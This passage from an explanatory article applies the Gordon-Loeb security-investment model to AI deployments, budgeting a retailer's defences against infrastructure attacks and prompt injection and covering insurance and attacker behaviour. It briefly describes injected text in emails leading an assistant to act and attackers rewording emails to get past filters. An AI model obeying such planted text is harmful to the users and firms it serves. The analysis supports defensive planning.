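Gordon and Loeb also tried a formula in which very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. With the same α and a potential loss of $400,000, spending was worthwhile only if *v* was between about 10% and 70%. An assistant that obeys almost any planted text may likewise be too vulnerable for a slightly better filter to be worth buying. The retailer might do better to remove the assistant's access to customer records.

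### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their formulas, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. For an expected loss of $500,000, the limit is about $183,900. When β is 1, the limit is 25%, or $125,000, which is just above the $123,600 in the example.

The proof assumes that the first dollar spent on security does some good and that each later dollar does less. It leaves out fixed costs and security measures that can only be bought in large increments. It also assumes that the firm is indifferent between options with the same average outcome, however risky they are. The analysis covers only one threat to one set of information.

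According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians later extended the limit to many other formulas, but it isn't universal. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found exceptions that satisfy all of the original conditions. They come as close as one likes to a case in which $500,000 of spending would remove a $500,000 expected loss completely, and spending *z* leaves

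$500,000 × (1 − z ÷ $500,000)²

Adding *z* and finding the lowest total gives $250,000, half of the expected loss. Willemson relaxed one smoothness condition and found cases in which the best spending approaches 100% of the expected loss. Kjell Hausken had earlier exceeded the limit with formulas that differ more from the original model, including one in which the first dollars spent achieve little.

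A single large purchase can also exceed the limit. If an $80,000 project is the only way to remove an expected loss of $100,000, the firm should buy it, even though it costs 80% of the loss.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless treats the limit as a ceiling for controls on AI agents, and says that a firm spending more than a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. That is too strict, since a new permission system for agents may be worth little until it is finished. A budget above 37% of the expected harm may still be right, but it is a good reason to check the estimates.

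### Two kinds of attack

When a firm divides money between two risks, the last dollar spent on each should save the same amount. If the last dollar spent on infrastructure saves $3 and the last dollar spent on the model saves $1.50, the firm should move money from the model to infrastructure until the savings are equal. If it has enough money, it should keep spending on both until the last dollar spent on each saves $1.

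Suppose the retailer expects to lose $750,000 a year from infrastructure attacks and $400,000 from prompt injection, and that the formula above applies to both, with α at 0.00001 and β at 1. With a budget of $150,000, it should spend about $102,300 on infrastructure and $47,700 on prompt injection. The last dollar spent on each saves $1.83. With less than about $36,900, it should spend everything on infrastructure, even though prompt injection causes more than a third of the expected loss.

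The most vulnerable system shouldn't always get the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives the example of an appliance maker that allocates its security budget among 20 sets of information in $1 million increments. The paper's formulas give $4 million to a set worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach, but only $3 million to an equally valuable set with an 80% chance. The paper assumes that spending reduces the chance of a breach faster on more vulnerable systems, so the firm sooner reaches the point where another $1 million reduces expected losses by less than $1 million.

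### A worked budget

Most real defences come as whole projects, and some protect against both kinds of attack. The retailer can handle this by buying one project at a time and recalculating what is left. It starts with these yearly losses:

Infrastructure attacks: 15% × $5,000,000 = $750,000  
Prompt injection: 10% × $4,000,000 = $400,000  
Adversarial inputs: 2% × $500,000 = $10,000

At each step, the retailer picks the project that saves the most per dollar. Each percentage applies to the loss that remains after the earlier projects, and the money is in addition to spending on basics such as logins.

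| Project | Yearly cost | Effect | Saving when bought in this order | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | $150,000 | Cut infrastructure and injection losses by 40% | $460,000 | $3.07 |
| Patching and package checks | $100,000 | Cut infrastructure losses by 30% | $135,000 | $1.35 |
| Injection filters and testing | $80,000 | Cut injection losses by 40% | $96,000 | $1.20 |
| Robust retraining | $150,000 | Cuts adversarial-input losses by 60% | $6,000 | $0.04 |

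The retailer should buy the first three. They cost $330,000 and reduce the expected loss from $1,160,000 to $469,000, so the net gain is $361,000 a year. Retraining would cost 25 times what it saves, which fits Raff and colleagues' argument that most firms don't need robust models.

Patching alone would have saved $225,000, and filters alone $160,000. Both save less here because the access limits have already removed 40% of the losses they would reduce. A firm that adds up each vendor's promised savings would expect to save $845,000 from the three projects instead of $691,000.

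The order matters only if the budget can't cover everything. With $250,000, the retailer should buy access limits and patching. With $230,000, it can't afford both, so it should buy access limits and filters.

The retailer would spend about 45% of the $330,000 on access limits, a shared control, 30% on infrastructure and 24% on the model. If it divided the cost of the access limits according to the losses they prevent in each area, the split would be roughly 60% infrastructure and 40% model. Both ways of counting are reasonable, so a target such as "half for the model" doesn't mean much until the firm decides how to count shared controls.

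### How wrong the estimates can be

Access limits are worth buying even if they work much less well than assumed. They pay for themselves if they cut the two losses by at least 13%, about a third of the assumed effect. If they work better than assumed, though, the other projects save less. With a cut of 60%, patching would save only $90,000 and filters $64,000, and each would cost more than it saved.

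The case for filters is much weaker. Once the retailer has bought access limits, filters are worth buying only if the yearly probability of a serious injection is above 8.3%, and the retailer estimates it at 10%. Filters become a better purchase than patching above 11.25%, and a better first purchase than access limits above 21.4%.

Filters also have to keep working. If attackers learn to reword their emails and the cut falls from 40% to 10%, the saving drops to $24,000 and the $80,000 is no longer worth spending. The cut has to be at least one third to justify the price. The retailer might insist on a one-year contract so that it can drop a filter that stops working.

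Filters pay for themselves if the expected injection loss before any new defences is above about $333,000. That was true in only 28% of the cases in the FAIR simulation, but the losses in those cases were large enough to make filters worthwhile on average. Learning the true expected loss before deciding whether to buy them would be worth about $39,000 to the retailer on average, so it would be sensible to spend part of that on better logs and a realistic test of the assistant first.

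### Four kinds of organisation

Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* divides the risks of generative AI into five groups: unapproved use by staff, building a foundation model, hosting a model, using a managed model, and active attacks. Three of these correspond roughly to kinds of organisation, but a firm whose AI agents can spend money needs its own category.

The table applies the same three projects, with the same percentage effects, to four organisations. The firm with agents and the self-hoster pay what the retailer pays, the chatbot user pays a tenth as much, and the frontier developer pays 100 times as much.

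| Organisation | Infrastructure loss | Injection loss | What to buy, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chatbot without tools | $40,000 | $10,000 | Access limits |
| Firm whose agents pay or send email | $750,000 | $1 million | Filters, access limits, patching |
| Firm that hosts its own model | $1.5 million | $120,000 | Patching, access limits |
| Frontier developer | $100 million | $20 million | Access limits, patching |

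For the chatbot user, the size of a loss is most likely to change first. An injection may produce nothing worse than an embarrassing answer if the chatbot reads only public product pages, but it could leak customer records once someone connects the chatbot to them. With a 2% yearly probability of an incident, filters become worth their $8,000 once an incident would cost about $1.7 million. The loss estimate should also include costs that the supplier won't cover. The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier*, on AI bought from third parties, counts regulatory and legal liability among the losses.

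For the firm with agents, the probability of injection is the first input to change, because every new inbox or website an agent reads gives attackers another way in. At the table's assumed rate of 25% a year, filters rank slightly ahead of access limits. But access limits can also make each loss smaller. If they include a cap on payments and cut injection losses by 70% instead of 40%, they rank first again by a wide margin.

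*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to include this. If *x* is how widely a firm deploys AI and *d* is what it spends on security, the probability of a breach is *x* ÷ (*x* + *d*). The damage is proportional to *x* and to the authority given to the AI. If *x* and *d* are equal and the firm then doubles its deployment without spending more on security, the breach probability rises from one half to two thirds and the damage doubles, so the expected loss is about 2.7 times as high.

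Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI more authority before they have learned to control it. Under that assumption, if breaches are very costly, a firm can be better off deploying less AI when the model improves. This result doesn't hold when the firm can use the better model without giving it more access. So before a firm gives an agent a more capable model, it should check whether the agent also needs more permissions.

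For the self-hoster, the probability of an infrastructure attack is likely to change first, since it can rise sharply overnight if someone exposes the model server to the internet. Patching is the best first purchase whenever expected losses from infrastructure attacks are more than eight times those from injection. Adding a missing login still comes before everything in the table, because strangers will find a server without one.

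For the frontier developer, stolen weights are the largest expected loss. The $100 million figure is based on an assumed 2% yearly chance of losing $5 billion. Cutting that chance to 1% would save more than eliminating injection losses. As new models become more valuable or more dangerous, a theft would cost more even if it were no more likely. The table leaves out distillation. Defending against it requires account checks rather than any of these projects.

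### Losses too large to average

A 50% chance each year of losing $400,000 and a 0.5% chance of losing $40 million have the same expected annual loss, $200,000. The retailer could survive losing $400,000, but losing $40 million would close it. If a $120,000 project halved the chance of the $40 million loss, it would reduce the expected loss by only $100,000, yet the owners might sensibly buy it to protect the business. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason.

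Insurers have to price such risks. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates a market in which premiums include expected losses, expenses, and an extra charge for unusually large losses. It multiplies that charge by 2.56. If the retailer gave its $40 million risk the same extra weight, the $100,000 saving would count as $256,000 and the project would be easy to justify. The multiplier is a simulation setting, though, and real insurers might charge much more or less.

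Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for pricing real policies:

Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is how much the customer uses AI, and accumulation is an extra charge for events that hit many customers at once. For example, the retailer's expected injection loss is $400,000, with no adjustment for its sector. With a 25% discount for good controls, a 30% accumulation charge and a 10% margin for the insurer, the premium would be about $433,000.

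Because few firms have made claims for AI losses, Trout and colleagues want to estimate the probability of a loss from tests of how often a system fails in normal use, and its severity from red-team attacks. This is reasonable for accidents, which happen more often when people use a system more. It is less reliable for attacks, because tests can't measure how many criminals will try. The group also wants larger discounts for injection defences that enforce a fixed rule than for filters an attacker can get around with the right wording. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can price these risks.

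Insurance also changes what a defence is worth to the firm. The retailer's filters save $96,000 a year, but if an insurer pays 80% of any loss, the retailer keeps only $19,200 of that. The insurer would have to cut the premium by at least $60,800 to make the filters worth $80,000 to the retailer.

The retailer should first find out whether its policy covers prompt injection. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found it unclear whether an injection counts as "unauthorized access" under an ordinary cyber policy. The comparison relied on what insurers say publicly, and an actual contract may be worded more narrowly.

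The largest losses may not be insurable. Trout and colleagues report that three model suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so a single flaw could lead thousands of firms to file claims in the same week. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. A frontier developer can't rely on insurance for the worst outcomes of a stolen model, so it should set a minimum level of protection, even if the average loss would justify less.

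Attacks can also cluster in time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each attack temporarily makes another more likely, as happens after criminals learn of a new flaw. In its illustrative example, a background rate of 27 attacks becomes an average of 67.5 once these follow-on attacks are included. Adjusting spending as attacks arrived did better in the simulations than following a fixed plan. The retailer could hold back part of its budget, for example to pay for emergency help when a new injection trick starts to spread.

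### Harm to other people

A firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little if a breach also hurts its customers. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that Gordon and colleagues later added such harm to their model and found that it raises the socially optimal level of spending by at most 37% of the expected harm to others.

In the earlier example, a breach had a 10% chance of costing the firm $5 million. If the breach would also cost customers $2 million, the best amount to spend rises from about $123,600 to $164,600. The extra $41,000 is about a fifth of the customers' $200,000 expected loss. The firm has little financial reason to spend it unless a court, a contract or a regulator requires the firm to pay for the harm.

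This could matter a great deal at a frontier developer. With access limits already in place, injection filters would save the developer in the table $4.8 million a year and cost $8 million, so it wouldn't buy them for its own protection. But if injection attacks on its model also cost customers $50 million a year and the filters prevented 40% of that, the total saving would be $24.8 million. Customers would have to give the developer a reason to care about their losses, for instance by choosing suppliers based on independent injection tests.

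### Attackers who switch sides

The calculation so far assumes that defending against one kind of attack doesn't change the losses from the other. In practice, a thief who can no longer fool the assistant may buy a stolen key instead, and some of the prevented loss then reappears elsewhere. The table shows how much can reappear before each of the retailer's projects stops being worth its price.

| Project | Saving | Cost | Share of the saving that can reappear |
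|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | $460,000 | $150,000 | 67% |
| Patching and package checks | $135,000 | $100,000 | 26% |
| Injection filters and testing | $96,000 | $80,000 | 17% |

Access limits have the most room for error. Attackers are also less likely to gain by switching between the model and the infrastructure, because the limits restrict both a stolen key and a hijacked agent.

The worst case is a patient attacker who studies both routes and picks the easier one. Suppose this attacker has a 15% chance of success through the infrastructure and a 10% chance through the model, and either would cost the firm $5 million. If the firm cuts the infrastructure chance to 8%, the attacker switches to the model and still has a 10% chance. The firm's expected loss falls by $250,000 instead of the $350,000 it planned on, and more spending on infrastructure alone would not reduce it further.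 Against such an attacker, the firm should make the two routes about equally hard. This advice suits a frontier developer facing a state better than it suits a retailer, because most of the retailer's attackers probably know only one or two methods.

Good defences may also persuade attackers to give up. In the model of Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the firm chooses its defences first, and the attacker then decides how much to spend looking for a flaw. The attacker earns money for each day between breaking in and being shut out. Trying is not worth it if

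m × μ ≥ g × r

Here *m* is the rate at which the firm finds flaws before the attacker does, and μ is the rate at which it repairs a break-in. *g* is the attacker's gain per day, and *r* is how much each dollar of effort adds to the attacker's daily rate of finding the flaw.

Suppose the attacker would gain $1,000 a day and each dollar it spends adds 0.0001 to the daily rate, so that *g* × *r* is 0.1. A firm that takes ten days on average to find a flaw and five days to repair a break-in has *m* × μ = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The attacker attempts a break-in and succeeds 55% of the time. If the firm cuts the repair time to one day, *m* × μ rises to 0.1 and the attacker gives up, even though the firm finds flaws no faster.

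Majumdar and Chavan conclude that a firm should pay for enough protection to make attackers stop only when finding flaws is cheap. When the cost is moderate, the firm should buy some protection and expect attacks to continue. When the cost is high, it should add nothing and accept the remaining risk. Majumdar and Chavan also assume that attackers can see how well the firm defends itself and have only one flaw to look for. A criminal who emails the retailer doesn't know how quickly its staff respond, so the retailer would have to show how well it is defended, perhaps by visibly closing accounts after failed attempts.

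Other models in which attackers respond to the defender produce more extreme results. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss, well above the 37% limit. A small change in the system's vulnerability can also switch the best choice from going "all in" to spending nothing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a fixed budget between detection and prevention, and concludes that all of it should go to prevention once attackers are capable enough.

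This seems to contradict Majumdar and Chavan, who find that responding faster can stop attacks altogether. The results differ because the two models are built on different assumptions about an attacker who gets caught. In the race to find a flaw, repairing the break-in ends the attacker's income. In the model of the financial system, detection diverts some attacks into rarer and larger losses. The retailer can check its own cases to see which assumption fits better. If closing a fraudulent account usually stops the attacker, more of the budget should go to monitoring, but if the same people return a week later with stolen keys, it should go to access limits.
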